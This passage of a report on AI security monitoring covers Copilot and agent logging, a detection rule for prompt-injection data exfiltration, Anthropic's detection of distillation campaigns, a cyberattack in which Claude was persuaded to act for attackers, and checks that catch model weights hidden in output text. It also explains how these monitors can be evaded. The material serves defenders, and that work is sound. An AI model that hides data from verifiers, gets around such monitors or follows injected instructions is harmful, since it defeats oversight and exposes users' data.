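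Microsoft had all four working by October 2025. In November, two failed again in Datadog's tests, and in March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. A company can easily run a similar test by performing a known action on a schedule, such as asking Copilot to read a dummy file, and raising an alert if the matching record does not appear within a day.

### Monitoring agents in Defender

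Many companies that use Copilot now also build their own agents, which Microsoft monitors through a separate product, Agent 365. It went on general sale in May 2026, and it keeps a register of an organisation's agents and collects records of their activity. Defender XDR, Microsoft's threat-detection software, uses the same data. Microsoft (2026) reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents.

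Scalzi (2026), in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, lists the agents visible to Defender in early November, including those built in Copilot Studio, in Microsoft's developer platform Foundry, or in Copilot's own Agent Builder. Agents from other companies are visible if their developers connect them with Microsoft's toolkit. Defender can also monitor four coding agents on employees' computers, including Claude Code and Codex, but that feature is still in a test version. Microsoft 365 Copilot is not on the list because Microsoft operates it and treats it as an assistant. A security team that has set up agent monitoring therefore still has to collect Copilot's records separately.

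Each managed agent gets an identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts, with named owners, a sign-in log and a risk score. This lets a company find the person responsible for an agent on its own systems, though it helps less when the agent acts on someone else's. LevelBlue's *Monitoring Agents and SaaS AI Platforms with Microsoft Agent 365 [Part 1]* warns that nobody is accountable for an agent without an owner, and recommends checking the directory for such agents. It also explains that when a person starts an agent, the AgentId field contains only zeros and the agent's real identifier is in the TargetAgentId field, so searching AgentId alone misses every run that a person started.

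The records end up in several tables, some in Defender and some in Sentinel, Microsoft's system for collecting security logs.

| Records | Where they land | Agent 365 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's own interactions | Purview's audit log; CloudAppEvents in Defender; CopilotActivity in Sentinel | Not needed for the audit log |
| Agents' runs, model calls and tool calls | CloudAppEvents in Defender; UnifiedAgentObservability in Sentinel | Needed for investigation in Defender |
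| List of agents and their settings | AgentsInfo in Defender | Needed |
| Actions caught by real-time rules | BehaviorInfo in Defender | Needed |

The licence requirement began on 1 July 2026. Licensing School's *Agent 365 FAQs* (2026) says that every Microsoft cloud customer gets agent identities and a basic inventory free, while threat detection requires a licence for each user who needs it. The licence is part of Microsoft's E7 plan. It is also available as an add-on, which in June required both the E5 plan and Copilot, according to LevelBlue.

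Microsoft also warned in its transition guide that the July change would stop companies' existing Agent 365 rules from blocking suspicious actions until an administrator recreated them in a new menu. Rule matches would no longer raise alerts either and would only add rows to BehaviorInfo, so a team that missed the notice would just have seen fewer alerts.

LevelBlue ran into a similar problem in its lab. One of two required connectors was off, and for days the system accepted the agents' data while the CloudAppEvents table stayed empty. The company advises customers to check that the table contains rows, because the receiving service reports success even when it discards all the data.

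Defender can also check a Copilot Studio agent's tool calls before they run. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that if Defender takes too long to respond, the agent assumes approval and continues. This keeps a slow security service from halting a company's agents, but it can let an unchecked call through. Scalzi found a default real-time rule that only records what it catches, and suggested adding one that blocks.

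According to Microsoft's privacy page, an agent's developers decide what goes into its traces, which may or may not include session text. Defender keeps session data for up to 30 days, and the inventory and data shared with Defender XDR for up to 180 days. If an attack is discovered after six weeks, an investigator may therefore have a list of tool calls but no session text.

When employees use a personal ChatGPT or Claude account at work, even less is recorded. Defender can log the visit, the device and the amount of data sent from a company computer, but not the text of the conversation.

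### A rule that joins three events

An attack like EchoLeak needs access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and says he had already seen such attacks in a dozen products. A detection rule can check the logs for the same combination.

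In this invented example, a company's employees use Copilot 10,000 times on a working day. The security team writes a rule that raises an alert when all of the following are true:

1. Copilot read an email or document from outside the company.
2. In the same interaction, it opened a file labelled "Confidential".
3. Within two minutes, the user's computer sent a request to an address outside the company.

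None of these events is suspicious on its own. Sales staff get email from outside all day, and much of the company's use of Copilot is to find confidential files. Computers constantly contact outside addresses, often just to load a picture. Suppose that 3,000 of the day's interactions meet the first condition, 1,500 the second and 2,000 the third. Alerting on any single condition would produce at least 1,500 alerts a day, far more than the team could review.

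If the three conditions were unrelated, about 90 interactions a day would meet all of them by chance (10,000 × 0.30 × 0.15 × 0.20). The real number would probably be higher, because some ordinary work meets all three. A lawyer might ask Copilot to compare a supplier's draft contract with a confidential price list, then open the supplier's website. A recruiter might check an applicant's emailed salary request against the internal pay bands while the browser loads a logo from the applicant's signature.

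The team could narrow the rule to senders who have never written to the company before and addresses that no employee has contacted in the past month. Say this leaves four alerts a day, or about 1,000 in a working year, of which one is a real attack. The false positive rate would be very low, at about 0.04%. Precision would be only 0.1%, but one person could review the day's four alerts in a morning.

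Narrowing the rule also makes it easier to evade, because an attacker who has taken over a regular supplier's mailbox would not count as a new sender. EchoLeak also got around a list of approved destinations, so a familiar address does not prove that a request is harmless. The team might do better to keep the broad rule and use these details to rank its alerts.

The rule is also harder to build than it looks. Copilot's record contains an email's identifier but not its sender, so the rule has to look up the sender in the mail log. It also has to translate the confidentiality label from a code, and many sensitive files have no label. The documented fields include no separate time for each item, so the rule cannot tell whether Copilot read the outside email before or after the confidential file. The outbound request is in another log that shares no identifier with Copilot's record, so the rule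 can match the two only by user and time. If a cloud provider's server makes the request on the user's behalf, the company may not see it.

This is easier with custom agents. Defender stores each logged tool call in its own row with a timestamp and a conversation ID, so the rule can require the events to occur in order within one conversation.

Any rule like this fails if the log is missing an event the rule depends on. Before Microsoft's fix in August 2025, if the log omitted the confidential file from an interaction, that interaction would not have met the second condition, and the team would have received no alert or error message.

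When an alert arrives, the stored conversation is probably the quickest way to judge it. If the lawyer asked for a comparison with the price list, Copilot had an obvious reason to open the list. If an employee asked when the office closes for Christmas and Copilot opened the price list, the analyst should next check the outside email for text addressed to an AI. To prevent the combination from arising, Reddy and Gujral suggest that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and use outside material only when the user asks for it. This would stop many attacks but make the assistant less useful to anyone whose work arrives by email.

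## Detecting model theft: the 2026 distillation campaigns against Claude

The Copilot detection rule linked three events involving the same employee. A company that sells access to an AI model may have to link events from thousands of customer accounts to notice that somebody is copying the model.

Someone can copy a model by stealing its weights or by distilling it, which means training another model on its outputs. Distillation requires only customer accounts and a great many requests. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling Claude, Anthropic's family of models, without permission violates the company's terms of service.

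### The February disclosure

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at over 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | What Anthropic says gave it away |
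|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a scoring guide, rewording politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
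| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. A programmer using a coding agent can produce that many in a few days, because each tool call usually needs another exchange, so a simple cap on requests per account would have caught little.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies used proxy services, which resell access through large pools of fraudulent accounts and replace any that are banned. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

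Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A detector tuned to the previous month's requests would struggle with traffic that changes this quickly.

In response, Anthropic built classifiers to detect distillation traffic and tools to spot coordinated accounts. It tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most. It also began sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Anthropic said it was working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

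### Comparing requests across accounts

Anthropic gives an example of the kind of prompt it saw, which instructs Claude to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights based on real data, with complete reasoning. Any consultant might write such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

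The company has not published its detection software, but the signals it describes suggest a procedure roughly like this:

1. Link accounts that share a payment card, a range of network addresses or a pattern in their email addresses.
2. Check whether linked accounts start, stop and change subject together. DeepSeek's accounts seemed to share out the work among themselves, as a company's servers do.
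3. Compare the wording of their prompts with a measure of similarity, as PhotoDNA does with pictures, since an ordinary hash would miss the variations.
4. Look at which topics the group covers as a whole. Ordinary customers ask about all sorts of things, while a distiller's accounts work through the few skills it wants.

These signals are unusual only in combination, because each one has innocent explanations. A university may pay for 500 students with one card. Scheduled jobs often start on the hour, and any app built on Claude sends the same standing instructions with every request. Companies that test AI models cover topics systematically.

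A joint advisory published in September 2026 by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), recommends that providers also watch for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed. It adds a second signal, subscriptions with far more use than one person could produce, because the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The advisory also recommends that providers, cloud platforms and resellers share information, because a campaign split among several of them may look small to each.

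Most of this needs only the endpoint log and the billing records. Comparing prompts also requires their text, but software can compare them without a person reading the conversations. Sometimes there is no text to compare. Anthropic describes a research platform that reached Claude through a service with a zero-data-retention arrangement, which hid what the platform's users were asking. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

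### PRADA and its limits

Researchers proposed judging the pattern of queries, rather than each query separately, well before chatbots became popular. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) presented a detector for attempts to copy image classifiers through their endpoints. Attackers at the time often started with a few real pictures and altered them slightly to make many more. PRADA measured how far each new picture was from the same customer's earlier ones. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary customers but tend not to for altered pictures, so PRADA raised an alarm when they departed too far from the curve. It detected all the previously known attacks it was tested on, with no false positives.

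Later attacks avoided such odd queries. *D-ADD* (2025) simulated a thief copying a classifier of handwritten digits by sending it pictures of clothing. These were natural pictures from an existing collection, so the distances between them looked normal and PRADA missed the attack. PRADA also missed two methods that generate queries from scratch.

PRADA also examines only one customer at a time, a weakness that matters more for the Claude campaigns. Somebody with 20,000 accounts can give each one a small, unremarkable share of the queries. Providers still look at the distribution of queries, but they now have to do so for groups of accounts, and they need payment and network data to identify those groups.

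### How many flagged accounts are thieves?

A test that produces no false positives on a handful of datasets could still produce many on a service with a million customers. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 200 of which belong to thieves, and its detector catches 95% of the thieves with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag 190 thieves and about 1,000 of the 999,800 harmless accounts, so its precision would be about 16% (190 of 1,190 flagged accounts).

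Now suppose the provider acts on a flagged account only if the account also has payment or network details in common with a known proxy service. Say 80% of the flagged thieves meet this second condition, but only 1% of the flagged harmless accounts do.

| Rule | Thieves flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 190 | 1,000 | 16% |
| Both signals, if few harmless accounts trip both | 152 | 10 | 94% |
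| Both signals, if 30% of the flagged harmless accounts trip both | 152 | 300 | 34% |

Adding the second signal greatly raises the precision but misses 48 thieves instead of 10. The last row shows that a second signal helps much less if the innocent accounts that trip it are the same ones that tripped the first. For example, a small software company might trip every signal by sending the same template from fifty accounts, paying for them all with one card and connecting through a commercial proxy.

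Precision also depends on how common the thieves are. If 20,000 of the million accounts belonged to a proxy network, the first signal alone would flag 19,000 of them and 980 harmless accounts, a precision of 95%. A huge network is therefore easier to act against than a small, careful one, although some of the people behind its accounts may be ordinary customers who don't know the reseller is fraudulent.

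The right response depends on these numbers too. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the stolen data are worth less. At 16% precision, about five in six customers who got altered answers would be innocent, and because the changes are subtle, they might never find out why their results had got worse. Asking flagged customers for proof of identity seems a much better first step, because innocent customers would lose only a few minutes and would know they had been flagged.

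### The campaigns after February

The disclosure did not stop the campaigns. In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had carried out nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026). By September, the figure for Alibaba was over 151 million exchanges from May to July. The two periods overlap only partly, so outsiders can't tell how much Alibaba's traffic grew and how much Anthropic's detection improved.

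The September figure is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which attributes campaigns since February to seven Chinese companies. It counts over 23 million exchanges by Moonshot from May to July, and over 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July. The others include Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

Alibaba's campaign showed the expected signs of distillation. It added the same fixed text to every request, and at its peak it sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account's proxy network is not enough to identify who sent a given request. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind such traffic and act against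 all its accounts together.

Moonshot's traffic must have been much harder to recognise. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. The requests came from real users, with no repeated template or narrow range of topics. Comparing topics or wording across accounts would probably find little, leaving payment, network and other metadata as the means of detection.

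Some of the data consisted of transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which SenseTime bought from data vendors. Monitoring SenseTime's own requests could not detect this, because those people were using Claude for their own purposes, through accounts SenseTime did not control.

Anthropic has since put more effort into making Claude's answers less useful for distillation. Claude now summarizes its reasoning instead of showing the full text, and Anthropic may require identity verification for accounts that show signs of resale or use from unsupported countries.

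### What outsiders could check

Anthropic published no logs, account identifiers or network addresses from the February campaigns. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the metadata led to particular researchers, or how many innocent accounts the company banned. The September report lists domains and a network address for an unrelated fraud involving fake dating apps, but none for the distillation campaigns. There are decent reasons to withhold such details, since publishing them would also warn the thieves. Anthropic is also an interested party. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it argued in the same February post that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China.

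The accused companies have said little. A day after the February post, The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) found no official statement from any of the three. Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Chinese government did respond, after US officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in July. According to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

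The general claim is more credible because others have made similar accusations. Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks in February, including one that used 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini. In an April memo, the White House accused "principally" China-based groups of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, and the security agencies named six companies in September.

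The details are less certain. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. The agencies and the White House say that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot mentions the Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. The government may have had other evidence. The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure its role in China's wider AI sector. It seems very likely that large-scale distillation took place, but outsiders have no good way to judge the exact counts or how much the companies gained.

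Security researchers made a similar complaint about Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which also relied on monitoring accounts. They criticised it for including few technical indicators, such as network addresses or file hashes, that other companies could have searched for in their own logs. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had persuaded Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. Much of what Claude did would look like ordinary security testing in isolation, so the sequence of an account's requests is more informative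 than any single request. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and added new classifiers.

### Limits on outbound traffic

Distillation produces an imitation of the model, while someone who steals the weights has the model itself and can run it without safeguards or monitoring. A large model's weights might take up a terabyte. If an intruder could send them out directly over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, the transfer would take about 13 minutes.

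The defender's main advantage is that a language model's weights are much larger than the text its server has to send out. The operator can therefore block all other outgoing connections, cap the amount of data that leaves each day, and set an alert for when more data leaves than the logged answers account for. But the server still has to send answers, so an intruder who controls it can try to hide the weights in them, a technique known as steganography.

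A rough upper bound shows how long a limit on text output could delay a theft. Suppose an endpoint sends a billion tokens a day, and the intruder can choose each one freely from 65,536 possible tokens, so that each carries 16 bits. The intruder could then send out 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, a day. A terabyte would take 500 days, by which time a better model would probably be available.

An intruder who hid 16 bits in every token would turn every answer into gibberish, and customers would complain on the first day. To keep the text readable, the intruder has to choose among plausible words and can hide far less. But large providers send far more text. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider a provider that sends a terabyte a day, equal to 500 billion tokens at 16 bits each. At that upper bound, an intruder could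 steal the weights in a single day. Such a provider cannot lower its cap on outgoing traffic without turning customers away, so it needs to reduce how much hidden data each token can carry.

### Re-running a sample of the answers

Rinberg and colleagues do this by checking that the model really would have produced the text that left the server. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and random seed should get almost exactly the same answer, and an intruder who hides data in the answer has to change some of its tokens. The system works as follows:

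1. A gateway between the model and the outside world logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the exact versions of the model and code.
2. A separate, isolated server picks logged exchanges at random. The intruder must not be able to predict the choice, or the hidden data would go into the answers that nobody checks.
3. That server passes the whole text through a trusted copy of the model once and obtains the probabilities of the next token at every position. This is several times faster than writing the answer again token by token.
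4. It scores how likely each token was, given the seed. Tokens with a good score are safe. A token with a poor score is suspicious if the model at least ranked it among its top few candidates, and dangerous if it did not.
5. Staff investigate if the discrepancies exceed a set threshold.

The check has to tolerate some mismatches because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs. In the experiments, this could happen at about 2% of tokens.

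The intruder can choose only tokens that the check would accept. A position with one acceptable token can carry no hidden data, and a position with two can carry one bit. If two positions in every hundred have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, a hundred tokens carry 2 bits instead of 1,600. The real bound is looser because Rinberg and colleagues make generous assumptions about the intruder, counting up to 3 bits for a suspicious token when the cut-off is the top eight candidates.

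They tested the method on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot users. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found that an intruder would have to use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity to stay undetected, which slows a theft by a factor of at least 200. In the example with a terabyte of traffic a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. With a billion tokens a day, it would take about 270 years instead of 500 days.

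That estimate of centuries assumes a single stream of text. Rinberg and colleagues also mention an intruder who compromises 10,000 servers and leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server sent a billion tokens a day, the leak would take ten days instead of 100,000, so the operator has to add up the traffic from all servers that hold the same weights.

The paper's abstract puts the false positive rate below 10⁻² (1%), but its introduction gives it as 10⁻² percent (0.01%). If the rate applies to each token, checking a billion tokens a day would produce 100,000 false flags a day at 0.01% and ten million at 1%. Even at 0.01%, about one in twenty legitimate 500-token answers would contain a flagged token. Nobody could investigate every flag, so someone has to decide how much evidence, from how many answers, justifies an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left that decision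 to the operator.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports a test of an alarm that a single dangerous token could set off. Over the course of 250 answers, the alarm went off for nearly all harmless streams of traffic. It never went off in one type of attack, where the intruder did not know the seed, because the altered tokens were all among the model's top candidates and counted only as suspicious.

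The study's own method adds up evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer, by more than 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding rarely causes and by less than 1 if it doesn't. If one honest answer in ten contains such a mismatch, for example, the monitor could multiply by 5.5 for each answer with one and by 0.5 for each without. The average factor for honest traffic is then 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. If an intruder's tokens raised the share of answers with such a mismatch to half, the score would typically pass the study's alarm level of 200 after about ten answers. Ville's inequality keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitoring runs. This limit on false alarms holds only while the prompts, the model and the software resemble those used for calibration,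 so an operator would have to recalibrate after every significant change.

The new method caught every attack by an intruder without the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. But the thousand test streams for each model were resampled from a few hundred real answers, so they are weaker evidence than a thousand independent streams would be. Intruders who knew the seed were harder to catch because they could limit their changes to tokens that were nearly tied. One who hid 0.03 bits per token on the same Qwen3-30B-A3B model went unnoticed for all 250 answers.

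The scheme depends on a log that the intruder cannot alter. Rinberg and colleagues assume an append-only, tamper-evident log and an uncompromised verification server, and they exclude side channels such as response timing. The scheme also does not cover an employee who steals a backup disk.

At 0.03 bits per token, the channel poses almost no threat to the weights. Sending out a terabyte would take about 700 years at a billion tokens a day. But the same intruder could use the channel to send out a 256-bit encryption key in fewer than 9,000 tokens, or about 17 answers of 500 tokens each.

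## A hospital sepsis model: measuring drift in the data and in performance

A deployed model can also fail without being attacked, either because it never suited the people it serves or because they have changed. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example. It scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss many cases.

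Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of about half of American patients, released the model's first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It was a logistic regression, which added up weighted facts about a patient and turned the total into a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes the researcher Karandeep Singh as saying that his hospital system, Michigan Medicine, alerted staff when an inpatient's score reached 6, and that many other institutions used a threshold of 5 or 6.

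### The 2021 validation

Singh and his colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), found sepsis in 2,552 of them. With alerts at a score of 6, the cases divide up like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
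|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model detected 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). Its false positive rate was 17% and its precision was 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

All three numbers depend on the threshold, so researchers compare models using the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

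Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It added that the model would likely have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model had flagged these patients, who had not received antibiotics in time. They are the strongest evidence for Epic's case, though the hospital would have had to handle 38 alerts for each of them. The threshold argument is weaker, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but increased the share of cases missed, already 67%, and left the AUC at 0.63.

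Much of the gap came from how Epic and Singh's team defined sepsis. Epic had used billing codes and set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used criteria closer to those of the US health authorities and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports Singh's view that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

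A later study of 77,000 Michigan patients showed how much the timing of the scores affected the model's measured performance. The model had an AUC of 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The AUC fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) gives the researchers' explanation that the model was probably picking up signs of the doctors' suspicion, such as tests and treatments. The team could repeat the evaluation with different cut-offs because the hospital had kept the scores from its normal operations. Without the times of the scores and the orders, the team could have calculated only the 0.87 figure.

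### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that date, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients on an average day, and 953 of them (9%) triggered an alert. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients, and 1,363 of them (21%) triggered an alert. The number of patients fell by 35% while alerts rose by 43%.

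The percentage rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were absent. If none of those absent patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, COVID-19 itself or both.

Michigan Medicine paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many. In this case, the nurses' complaints served as the monitoring. The study did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct.

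### Poor fit, different patients or a different disease

Drift covers only changes after deployment, although people often blame it for all such problems. The Michigan AUC of 0.63 is not evidence of drift. The higher figures came from Epic's three test sites and used a different definition of sepsis, so they cannot show that the model once worked better at Michigan. It seems simply to have been a poor fit there. The fit also varied elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 at nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse at the hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

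Covariate shift is a change in the mix of patients' ages, symptoms and test results, while a patient with given signs remains as likely to have sepsis as before. Concept shift is a change in the relation between the signs and the disease. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with sepsis. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict, the covariate shift is harmless. If it starts to see far older patients than any in the training data, the shift can do harm. A new microbe that is especially severe in children would cause a concept shift, because the same signs in a child would then indicate a different risk of sepsis.

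The remedies also differ. A hospital where the model never worked should retrain it or not switch it on. A hospital with sicker patients may only need a higher threshold or more nurses, while one with concept shift needs new training data. COVID-19 certainly changed the patient population and may well have changed what patients' clinical signs indicated, but the two changes cannot be distinguished from alert counts. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that different kinds of shift usually occur together.

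### What the population stability index measures

The cheapest way to look for drift is to compare the model's recent inputs or scores with older ones. Such input tests need no diagnoses, so a hospital can run them the same day. A common one is the population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to monitor credit scores. The analyst divides patients into bins, takes the share in each bin during a baseline period (*e*) and now (*a*), and adds up the following over all the bins:

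PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose 70% of patients used to have low scores, 20% medium and 10% high, and the shares are now 50%, 30% and 20%.

- Low: (0.50 − 0.70) × ln(0.50 / 0.70) = 0.067
- Medium: (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041
- High: (0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.069

The total PSI is about 0.18. No bin can lower the total, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.18 would be worth a closer look.

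Drift in the data does not show whether the model has become less accurate. In the invented figures below, the hospital sends an alert for every patient in the high bin. Only the mix of patients changes in one scenario, and only the disease changes in the other.

| | Baseline | Patients change | Disease changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with low, medium and high scores | 70, 20, 10% | 50, 30, 20% | 70, 20, 10% |
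| Share of each group that develops sepsis | 1, 5, 20% | 1, 5, 20% | 5, 5, 20% |
| PSI against the baseline | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Alerts per 1,000 patients | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Precision | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases caught | 54% | 67% | 31% |
| Sepsis among patients without an alert | 1.9% | 2.5% | 5.0% |

The PSI rises to 0.18 when the patients change, even though the model catches a larger share of cases than before. When the disease changes, the share of cases the model misses rises from less than half to more than two-thirds, but the PSI stays at zero, and the number of alerts and their precision stay the same.

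The index can also understate a change that overwhelms staff. Comparing the 24-hospital figures for the three weeks before and the three weeks after the first COVID-19 case gives a PSI of only 0.10 when patients are split into two bins, those with an alert and those without. More bins would give a higher value, which is another reason not to treat the usual cut-offs as fixed rules. The number of alerts per day was far more useful to the nurses.

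### Version 2 and its performance tests

A performance test compares the model's scores with the diagnoses. Researchers have run several such tests on version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022. This version combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and a hospital can train it on its own records.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had trained it locally. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

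| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Visits with sepsis | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

Version 1, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7 to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site, and its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 for scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But a threshold of 37, which works at Emory, would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan. MetroHealth had the lowest false positive rate, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

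These results also exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice, because version 2 is unreliable during that hour if there is no blood count yet. This removed 10 to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site.

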